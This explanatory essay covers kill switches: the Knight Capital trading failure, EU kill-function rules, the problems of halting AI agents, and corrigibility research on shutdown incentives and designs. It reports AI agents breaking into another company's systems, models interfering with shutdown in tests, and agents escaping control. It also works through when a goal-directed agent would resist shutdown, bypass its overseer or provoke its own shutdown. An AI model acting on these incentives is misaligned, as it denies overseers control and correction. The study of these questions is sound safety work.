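### What delay cost Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, caused about 45 minutes of unwanted trading and a loss of more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

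Knight had written new code for its order router, which ran on eight servers, but a technician copied the code to only seven. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of the new customer orders activated it. The function split each order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It no longer counted how many shares it had bought or sold, so it kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and about 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

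Between about 8.01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9.30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy.

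Knight then lost time because it had no procedure for halting the router. Its technology team tried to find and repair the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too. The team did not need to understand the fault before disconnecting the router. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

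The figure of $10 million a minute is an average. Knight's final loss depended on what its unwanted positions turned out to be worth, so stopping after half the time would not necessarily have halved the loss. But stopping sooner would have left the firm with much smaller positions.

An automatic limit could have stopped the orders faster than any person. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have crossed the limit in under a second. A limit this tight might also interrupt some legitimate trading, so a firm has to weigh the cost of occasional false stops against the cost of a real fault that continues for 45 minutes.

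### Kill functions in trading rules

US rules already required brokers to prevent erroneous orders, and the SEC found that Knight had broken them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) specifically requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order.

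The same regulation requires firms to set limits on an algorithm's orders before using it, and to be able to switch it off. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or always be in contact with someone who does. Every year, firms must test their controls with twice the highest volume of messages and trades they handled in the previous six months.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities markets authority, allows a firm to use a combination of switches and procedures that suit its systems instead of a single button. The procedures can be gradual to avoid disrupting the market, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them immediately.

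*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (European Commission, 2017) requires trading venues to have a kill function too, because a firm with a faulty system may be unable to cancel its own orders. Venues must also be able to cancel or revoke completed trades after certain malfunctions in their own systems, which gives them a limited way to undo harm.

These rules suggest why a stop needs several parts. If Knight had only cancelled its unexecuted orders, the router would have sent more. Switching off the router would still have left Knight with billions of dollars of unwanted positions.

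### Why AI agents are harder to halt

Halting an AI agent is in one respect easier than popular accounts suggest, because a language model only produces output, such as a request to send an email, and a separate program carries out the request. That program is conventional software, as Perez points out, so staff can revoke its passwords, close its accounts or cut its connections, whatever the model writes.

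The difficulty is finding and stopping everything the agent has set going. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order supplies and pay for them, and staff discover that it is ordering far too many gloves. They shut down the server it runs on. Several problems may remain:

- **Copies:** Another copy of the program may be running on a different server, or an automatic restart may bring the first one back.
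- **Instructions already sent:** Suppliers may go on filling the orders, and the bank may make a payment that the agent scheduled for that night.
- **Credentials:** The agent's bank login stays valid after the program ends, so another copy or an attacker could use it.
- **Dependence:** The pharmacy may rely on the same agent to reorder medicines, so halting the glove orders could also stop essential supplies.

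To reach a safe state, the hospital would have to hold the unfinished orders, revoke the agent's logins, stop every copy, and let staff take over the medicine orders. It would also need to keep the agent's records so staff could find what else it had done. The order of these steps matters because cutting the power first may corrupt the records without cancelling any orders. Perez notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt in a safe state but does not define one or explain how to reach it.

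A developer that has published its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, can shut down its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Even for unpublished models, deletion is difficult to verify. US regulators have ordered companies to delete models built with unlawfully collected data, but Perez notes that the regulators relied on sworn statements from the companies to confirm the deletion.

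Sometimes the people who need an AI system halted do not know who runs it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but it could not ask OpenAI to halt the agents at their source because it did not know where the intrusion came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

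EU trading firms must be able to trace each order to the algorithm behind it. Similar records of agents' actions would help companies find their own faulty agents sooner. The records would help a victim directly only if outsiders could also see them in an emergency.

### From one account to a data centre

People can halt an AI system at several levels. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), point out that each level has one or more owners with the technical control to stop the system, and that the owner may not be the system's developer.

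They also explain that most levels allow both narrow and broad stops. On a network, staff can block one address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, they can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader stops tend to disrupt more unrelated work. The table combines this idea with Perez's account of who typically controls each part of an agent system.

| What people stop | Who typically controls it | What may continue | What else the stop disrupts |
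|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's access to a model | The model provider | The customer's program, perhaps with another account or model | The customer's other uses of the model |
| The agent's access to a tool or service | The organisation using the agent | The program, which may retry or find another route | Other software that uses the same login |
| The server running the agent's program | The organisation using the agent, or its cloud company | Copies elsewhere and instructions already sent | Other programs on the server |
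| The servers running the model | The model provider | The agent's program and actions it has already requested | Every customer who uses the model there |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator, if the chips have a suitable control | Copies on other processors | All other work on those processors |
| The data centre's power | The data centre or electricity company | Copies elsewhere and effects outside the data centre | Every customer of the data centre |

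Feldgoise and colleagues argue that different incidents require different kinds of stops. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the provider may be able to block that customer. An agent that has escaped its operator's control without the operator noticing may require several broader stops and much more coordination. Before ordering a stop, officials would need to know where the incident comes from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who controls that stop, and how to verify that it worked.

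The hospital in the earlier example could begin by revoking the agent's logins at the bank and suppliers. The hospital controls these logins, so it can act without waiting for another company, and other hospitals can keep using the same model. If the model itself is faulty and causing problems for many customers, the provider may need to stop it everywhere.

A stop is less reliable when it depends on several organisations. If four must act, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so within an hour, the chance that all four will is about 66%. An organisation can improve the odds by arranging contacts in advance and by choosing stops it can carry out alone.

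Another approach is to make a system stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, reports a suggestion by Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, that data-centre chips could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if it did not arrive. This resembles a chemical plant that shuts down when it loses a signal.

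A keep-alive signal would help if the authorities could not reach a system to send a stop order. But a fault in the signal could halt hospitals and power companies that were doing nothing wrong, and the signal could not control chips that people had built or modified to work without it. The authorities would still have to detect a problem and decide to withhold the signal.

### How often people stop harmful AI systems

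Perez studied 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded every incident. Perez settled their disagreements using fixed rules and personal judgment, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops had the following sources:

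- companies' own decisions, such as withdrawing a product: 76
- orders by government agencies: 58
- court orders: 41
- cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers: 34
- technical cut-offs inside the system: 32

Most stops therefore came from an institution that was able and willing to intervene, and the fewest came from the automatic device that people often imagine as a kill switch.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was available but nobody used it. Perez judged that a stop was possible in the other 632, but that either the legal authority to require it or the necessary technology was missing. The results depended heavily on the type of harm.

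| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share with legal authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Technology was also missing in 30 of the 35 such incidents that involved agentic systems, which Perez defines as systems that pursue a goal over multiple steps with little human supervision. A law that lets an official halt a robot is of little use if the robot has no suitable stop. A biased risk score may stay in use even with a better off switch if no one has the authority to make its users switch it off.

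The study does not show that 80% of all AI faults continue unchecked, because a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to reach the database than a failure that makes the news. The coding rules also did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. After a security robot ran into a child at a shopping mall and resumed its patrol, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counted the incident as having no stop. For a collision that lasts a second, better sensors would probably help more than a stop button.

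The division between missing authority and missing technology is less certain. Perez's rules assigned any harm from AI-generated content that spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, to the legal category. Claude cited this rule for 331 of the 506 incidents in that category. Someone who thinks platforms lack reliable technology for detecting deepfakes could classify many of those incidents differently.

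In 80% of incidents, the two language models agreed on whether and how the system had been stopped, but in only 60% did they agree on whether stopping it had been possible. Perez also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or important. Perez changed the coding of five, so agreement between the models does not guarantee that the coding is right.

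The study contains little evidence about the kind of software agent that might run a hospital's purchasing. Of the 30 agentic systems for which stopping technology was missing, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots, and only 6 were software agents. Perez's finding that no incident was impossible to stop in principle offers limited reassurance, because Perez counted a stop as possible even if it relied on technology nobody had yet built.

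### Whether kill switches can work

Some critics reject the idea of an AI kill switch. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that it is "reductive" to imagine one switch for such a complex web of technologies. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, considers a global shutdown almost impossible.

This is a strong objection to a single switch for all AI, and probably a decisive one once people around the world have downloaded a model's weights. It is much weaker against switches for particular systems. Vermeer himself describes a local cut-off as technically trivial and thinks local interventions could have been enough in the incidents so far. The legal scholar Eran Kahana prefers to speak of an "ecosystem of actions" that can stop an AI system, isolate it or reduce what it does.

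**Graduated stops** let people act before they are certain that something is wrong. If a stop costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *H* if the fault is real, it is worth making on average when the probability of a real fault is greater than

C / H

Suppose a fault in its purchasing agent could lose the hospital €80,000, and that holding the agent's orders for an hour would prevent the loss but cost €800 in staff time. Holding the orders is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 1%. If shutting down the whole purchasing system would cost €20,000, the chance would have to be above 25%. A hospital that could only shut down the whole system would have to wait for better evidence while the possible losses grew.

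**Narrow permissions** limit the harm even if nobody notices the fault. The hospital could restrict the agent to approved suppliers and set a daily spending limit. It could also delay payments so that staff have time to cancel them. Suppose the agent wastes €2,000 a minute and staff take 40 minutes to stop it. Without a delay, the hospital loses €80,000. With a 30-minute delay, only the payments from the first 10 minutes go through, so it loses €20,000. With a delay of 40 minutes or more, staff can cancel every payment.

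But delays would also hold up genuine payments. Perez therefore recommends delays only for actions whose potential harm justifies them, except when waiting would itself be dangerous. For example, an agent that orders medicines in an emergency may need a low spending limit instead.

**Tested fallbacks** make it easier to stop a system that people depend on. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or supplying water, when an AI system is unavailable. At the Mayo Clinic, radiology specialists could still outline arteries by hand when an algorithm failed, though this took longer. A hospital whose staff no longer know how to order medicines without an AI agent has no comparable fallback, even if it keeps written instructions.

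The fallback also needs information that the faulty system cannot alter. Perez recommends keeping offline copies of essential records and regularly testing whether staff can restore them. Where AI controls physical equipment, Perez would require a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use. If an agent let a connected oven overheat, a child at home could stop the oven without an account or an understanding of the software.

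Drills reveal problems that people can miss in a written plan. The hospital could plant a harmless fault and time how long staff take to notice it, decide to stop the agent, find the right person, cancel pending orders, and switch to the fallback. Some drills should take place at night, when the people who know the system best may be at home. The hospital should also check whether cancelled orders stayed cancelled and whether any copy of the agent kept running.

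Restarting needs practice too. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. They let it fly again only after approving software changes and new pilot training, and each aircraft had to have the required corrections before its next flight. A hospital should likewise decide in advance what evidence of a repair it needs before switching its agent back on.

These measures do not remove every obstacle. Vermeer thinks that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even one that is easy to build, because stopping a system disrupts their operations and weakens their competitive position. Automatic limits can help, but companies may set them too high or turn them off. A developer that publishes a model's weights can hardly rely on stopping the model later, so it must decide before release whether it can accept the risks of never being able to recall it.

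## Whether a goal-directed AI system will let itself be stopped

An AI agent may have a reason to prevent people from stopping it, because once it has stopped it can no longer pursue its goal.

A goal-directed AI system may resist being stopped even if nobody programmed a survival instinct into it because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent has the goal of keeping the storerooms full, and staff decide to stop it because it is ordering far too many gloves. The storerooms will be emptier without the agent, so if it can foresee the stop and act to prevent it, doing so may best serve its goal.

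An agent that maximises a score gains by resisting a stop whenever

d × (V_on − V_off) > c

where *d* is the amount by which resisting lowers the chance of a stop, V_on and V_off are the scores the agent expects if it continues and if it stops, and *c* is the cost of resisting. If it expects 100 by continuing and 20 after a stop, and resisting lowers the chance of a stop by 50 percentage points, resisting is worthwhile at any cost below 40. (Words such as "goal" and "preference" mean only that an agent acts as if it had them.)

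The argument does not apply to every AI system. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, which almost certainly has no information about the possibility of being shut down and could not prevent it anyway. Some language models have interfered with shutdown instructions or failed to follow them in tests, including the tests described in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers disagree about the cause.

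### How many goals create the incentive

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines one such result, by Turner and colleagues, in which shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. An agent that cares about the distant future tends to do better by keeping other states within reach. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that they offer no extended argument for this.

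In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider agents that have learned their goals in training. Many different goals can fit an agent's behaviour in training equally well. If one of these goals favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent could revisit repeatedly produces another goal that still fits the training. This new goal favours staying on if the agent cares enough about the future. With *n* such states to swap, n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% when there are nine states.

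Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the number of possible goals is weak evidence of which goal training will produce. The calculation treats every goal that fits the training as equally likely, as if nothing an agent learned could carry over to a new situation. But a current model that has learned not to steal in familiar situations will usually decline to steal in an unfamiliar one, and it might likewise learn to honour requests to stop.

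Thorstad also points out that an agent may have several goals. Staying on might help the purchasing agent fill the storerooms, but stopping may be better overall if the agent also gives enough weight to what staff want. Thorstad mainly asks whether agents would resist a stop when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. Such a catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

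These objections considerably weaken the claim that resistance is likely by default. They weaken the basic argument less, since it applies to any agent that can influence its own shutdown and whose goals give too little weight to people's wish to stop it. A hospital usually cannot inspect an agent's goals, so it would want a design that removes the incentive to resist shutdown regardless of those goals.

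### Compensating an agent for being switched off

An early proposal was to make the agent indifferent to being destroyed. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of defection. The threat alone does not make the system safe, because the system could try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. It would have no reason to do so if it did not care whether the detonator went off.

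Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked out what such a design must achieve. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and they take a shutdown button as the simplest case. The agent maximises a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, which has to meet five requirements:

- The agent has a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
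- It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In one model of shutdown, an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent has a normal utility function, U_N, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The obvious design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, but it works only if the agent expects the same score from continuing as from shutting down. Suppose a purchasing agent expects a score of 10 from continuing. If shutdown is worth 3, the agent gains 7 by preventing it. If shutdown is worth 15, the agent gains 5 by causing it, and might misbehave on purpose so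 that staff press the button.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose using the second incentive by giving an agent the goal of being shut down. If the agent found a way to escape human control, it would switch itself off rather than harm anyone, which would also warn its developers that it had dangerous abilities. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the risk of the agent manipulating people into pressing the button is less serious than it seems. But an agent that manipulates people this way is not shutdownable, because staff could not treat its misbehaviour as an ordinary fault.

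Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects changed. If it negotiated a good contract and came to expect 14 from continuing, it would again have a reason to prevent a stop. Utility indifference therefore adds a payment that changes with the agent's prospects:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody presses it

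f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here *a* is the agent's first action, and E[ ] is the average score the agent expects under the stated conditions. If the agent expects 10 from continuing and 3 from shutting down, *f* is 7. If the score it expects from continuing rises to 14, *f* rises to 11. Adding *f* to the average of U_S always gives E[U_N | no press, a], so the agent expects the same score either way and will not give up even the smallest amount of score to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because *f* is already fixed by then and only U_S depends on what it does next.

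Soares and colleagues show that this falls short in two ways. The first is that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep its shutdown system working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. A version that ignores the stop button is worth 10 in normal use, and a version that obeys it takes slightly more effort and is worth 9.9. If someone pressed the button, the version that ignores it would score −1,000 on U_S. But the compensating term added to that score rises to 1,010, so the agent expects 10 from the dangerous version and 9.9 from the safe one. It therefore chooses the dangerous version, and would do so for any saving in effort, no matter how much harm could result.

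The formula also rewards "managing the news". Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only on heads, so the average score given no press is 10. The formula gives the agent the same score when the arm shuts it down, so its expected score is 10 overall and it builds the arm. Similarly, the purchasing agent might take reckless gambles with suppliers and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed.

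Soares and colleagues thought the second flaw might be fixable if the agent considered what would have happened without a press, instead of averaging over cases without one. The agent's lack of any reason to maintain the switch seemed harder to fix, because it follows directly from the balancing. The definition in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) captures this flaw by counting a shutdown problem as solved only if the human's expected utility is not negative. The indifferent agent with its unstoppable machinery can fail that test even though it never resists anyone.

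Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for resisting would not be enough either. If an agent is penalized for deception but still benefits from misleading people, it has a reason to look for methods that the definition of deception does not cover. They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. They also warn that somebody has to define a safe shutdown. If an agent runs building machinery, an instruction to dismantle everything it had started could keep parts of the agent running for days.

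### Learning that ignores interruptions

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then an operator shuts down the robot and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore brings only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important. If it could disable the shutdown button, it might learn to do that too.

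Orseau and Armstrong want interruptions to have no lasting effect on what an agent learns. In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's own choice of action. If the agent is in state *s*, it takes action *a* with probability

θ × I(s) × π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a | s)

An agent chooses its actions using its own policy, π. When an operator interrupts it, the agent instead follows a replacement policy, π_INT, which might be to stand still. I(s) is the probability that an interruption begins in state s, and θ limits how reliably the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

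Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′)
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

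Here *r* is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning uses 1 whether or not the operator shuts the robot down, because carrying is the best action available. Sarsa uses 1 when the robot carries a box and 0 when the operator shuts it down, which averages 0.5 if the two are equally likely. A robot using Sarsa therefore learns to avoid places where people interrupt it.

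Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.5 can earn a reward of 0.9 per step where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step where interruptions may occur. Without interruptions, the discounted totals are 1.8 and 2. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second option is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to choose the first. A small change fixes this. When an operator interrupts, Sarsa should calculate its target from an action that the agent's own policy would have chosen, not from the one the operator imposed.

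The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from every other, so it can recover from any mistake. The agent must also keep exploring, which is impossible if an interruption always stops it at the same point, so θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, has to start below 1 and approach it over time. For example, θ can be set to 1 − k/√n, where *n* is the number of visits to a state and *k* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *k* = 1, an interruption takes effect 90% of the time after 100 visits. An emergency stop that fails 10% of the time would be unacceptable on a real machine, so the result is more useful for routine interventions during training.

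Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers chose the right rewards, and they leave open whether policy-search algorithms can be made safely interruptible. Developers often train language models with algorithms from this family. Finally, an agent that behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it again has no reason to prepare for an interruption. For example, a hospital that shuts down its purchasing agent at 2 a.m. every night would want the agent to finish urgent orders first. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

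### The off-switch game

Indifference and safe interruptibility are both meant to stop an agent from caring about the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes an agent that benefits from leaving a person in control of the switch. The agent tries to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is, so the person's decision to switch it off gives it useful information.

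In the game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the uncertainty about *U* by adding a player called Nature, who first draws its value at random. The human knows the value drawn, but the robot knows only the probabilities of the possible values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

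Acting at once is worth E[U], the average value of the action, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who makes no mistakes, she allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when *U* is negative. The robot therefore gets *U* in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is the larger of *U* and 0 in every case. On average, deferring is worth

E[max(U, 0)]

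For every possible *U*, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that *U* might be positive but might also be negative.

Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2:

- Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
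- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot gains 4 on average by deferring, because the human stops the action in the 20% of cases where it would lose 20. The robot therefore defers even though it estimates that the action is good on balance.

The robot has a reason to preserve the switch only if the human's choice depends on *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would be worth only some fraction of E[U], and the robot would do at least as well by acting whenever E[U] was positive.

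### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

Deferring is worth more than acting, which is worth 4, only while her error rate *e* is below 1/3. Deferring is worth 5.6 if she errs 20% of the time, but 3.2 if she errs 40% of the time, in which case a robot that maximises *U* will bypass her.

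Human overseers often miss errors, but for this robot, wrongly stopping a share of good actions reduces the value of deferring twice as much as missing the same share of bad ones. If the overseer wrongly stops a share *w* of good actions and misses a share *m* of bad ones, deferring is worth 8 − 8w − 4m. An overseer who catches 70% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct outputs, like the team in the earlier example of 10,000 decisions a day, would make deferring worth 6.4. One who never missed a bad action but stopped 60% of good ones would make it worth only 3.2.

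Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, she allows the good action about 73% of the time and stops the bad one about 88% of the time, so deferring is worth about 5.4. Their example of a case where deferring is a bad idea is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is in no position to correct it, so giving the toddler a large red off switch would be irresponsible.

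The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's competence. In the table, the two possible values are still +10 and −20, but the robot is more confident that the action is good.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring wins if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
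| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never: at best, the two are equal |

An agent that is sure of its values therefore gains nothing by deferring, and it loses by deferring if the human might make a mistake. This is a serious problem for an agent that learns, since it becomes more confident as it gathers evidence. Losing the incentive to defer may do little harm if the agent is right, but an agent that is certain and wrong loses it too. Suppose the purchasing agent is certain that buying another 10,000 gloves is worth +10, when it is really worth −20. It then has no incentive to wait for approval, although the hospital wanted an off switch for exactly this kind of case.

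Soares and colleagues had anticipated a version of this problem, in which uncertainty makes an agent correctable only about the things it is uncertain about. They imagine an agent that maximises people's "internal satisfaction" and is uncertain only about what produces it. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because the programmers' mistake is in the goal, which the agent does not question.

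Later papers by Carey, by Neth, and by Garber and colleagues relax the game's assumptions, so the proof does not settle how agents would behave outside this simple model. Its lasting contribution is to state precisely when an agent benefits from human control. The agent must be uncertain about what the human wants, and the human must be good enough at choosing. Improving overseers' judgment could therefore give such an agent a stronger incentive to leave the switch alone, as well as help overseers notice faults.

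### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley asks which properties would make an agent interfere with its shutdown button, without assuming that the agent maximises a utility function. Thornley's theorems concern preferences between "lotteries", which are sets of possible histories, each with a probability. They rely on eight conditions, most of which look harmless.

| Condition | Meaning | Theorems that use it |
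|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available | First, second, third |
| Transitivity | If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z | First, second, third |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would choose next and takes this into account now | First |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y | First |
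| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two lotteries that it ranks equally makes no difference to it | First |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It does not care whether it tried to influence the button, only about the other features of the history | First |
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, it prefers one or ranks them exactly equal | Second, third |
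| Pareto Indifference | It ranks two histories equally if it achieves its goals to the same extent at each step and shutdown comes at the same time | Third |

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. If the agent prefers the outcome without a press, then by Better Chances it prefers a 90% chance of that outcome to a 50% chance, so it tries to prevent the press. If it prefers the outcome with a press, it tries to cause one. It reliably leaves the button alone only if it has neither preference.

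The second theorem implies that a useful agent will usually have one of these preferences. Thornley's example is an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts before either an early or a late shutdown. For either shutdown time, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short history, which ends in early shutdown, with a long one. Suppose the agent ranks a short history with 3 facts equally with a long history with 2. It must then prefer that short history to a long one with 1 fact, and prefer a long one with 3 facts to that short history. Each short history can therefore tie with at most one long history, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

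According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence the button. Influencing the button takes time and energy that the agent could use to pursue its goal, but a useful agent must be patient enough to give up something now for more later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it expects a shutdown tomorrow, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and discover the 101.

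### Training an aversion to interfering

To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, its designers have to make it violate at least one of the conditions. The natural choice is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, which they could make the agent violate by training it to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that this would be enough. No simple rule covers every way to influence a button, so an agent punished for some ways of interfering may learn to avoid only those. The aversion might also last throughout training but give way when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity to pursue its goal.

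Thorstad thinks this underestimates what a request to stop can change. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting it has found, but prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once someone asks. It might take the request as evidence that continuing would do harm, as in the off-switch game, or it might care about respecting people's wishes. In the second case, it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation without any special training about buttons.

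Thornley accepts that fully aligned agents, which always do what people want, would stop when people wanted them to, but considers alignment too difficult to rely on. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of full alignment and still respond to an urgent warning of catastrophe. That is plausible but helps little with ordinary stops. The hospital needs its purchasing agent to stop over a few pallets of gloves, even if staff give no reason and the agent has good grounds to think they are mistaken.

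### Preferences only between outcomes of equal length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up Completeness instead, by training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a history of the agent's actions and their results up to shutdown. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 if shutdown came at the same time. But it would have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, even if it found 0 facts in the shorter one and 5 in the longer one.

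This lack of preference cannot be indifference. If the agent were indifferent between two histories, adding one fact to either would make the agent prefer it. Under POST, adding a fact to the long history still leaves the agent without a preference. People sometimes lack a preference in this way between very different options. Someone who cannot decide between careers in law and music may remain undecided after the law firm offers another €100 a year.

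Thornley proves that Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), together with other conditions, implies a property called Neutrality+. Roughly, an agent with this property tries to do well for each possible shutdown time but ignores how likely each time is. An example shows how this could keep the agent from resisting shutdown.

| Action | Facts found if shutdown is early | Facts found if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown |
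|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Try to prevent a press | 4 | 9 | 90% |

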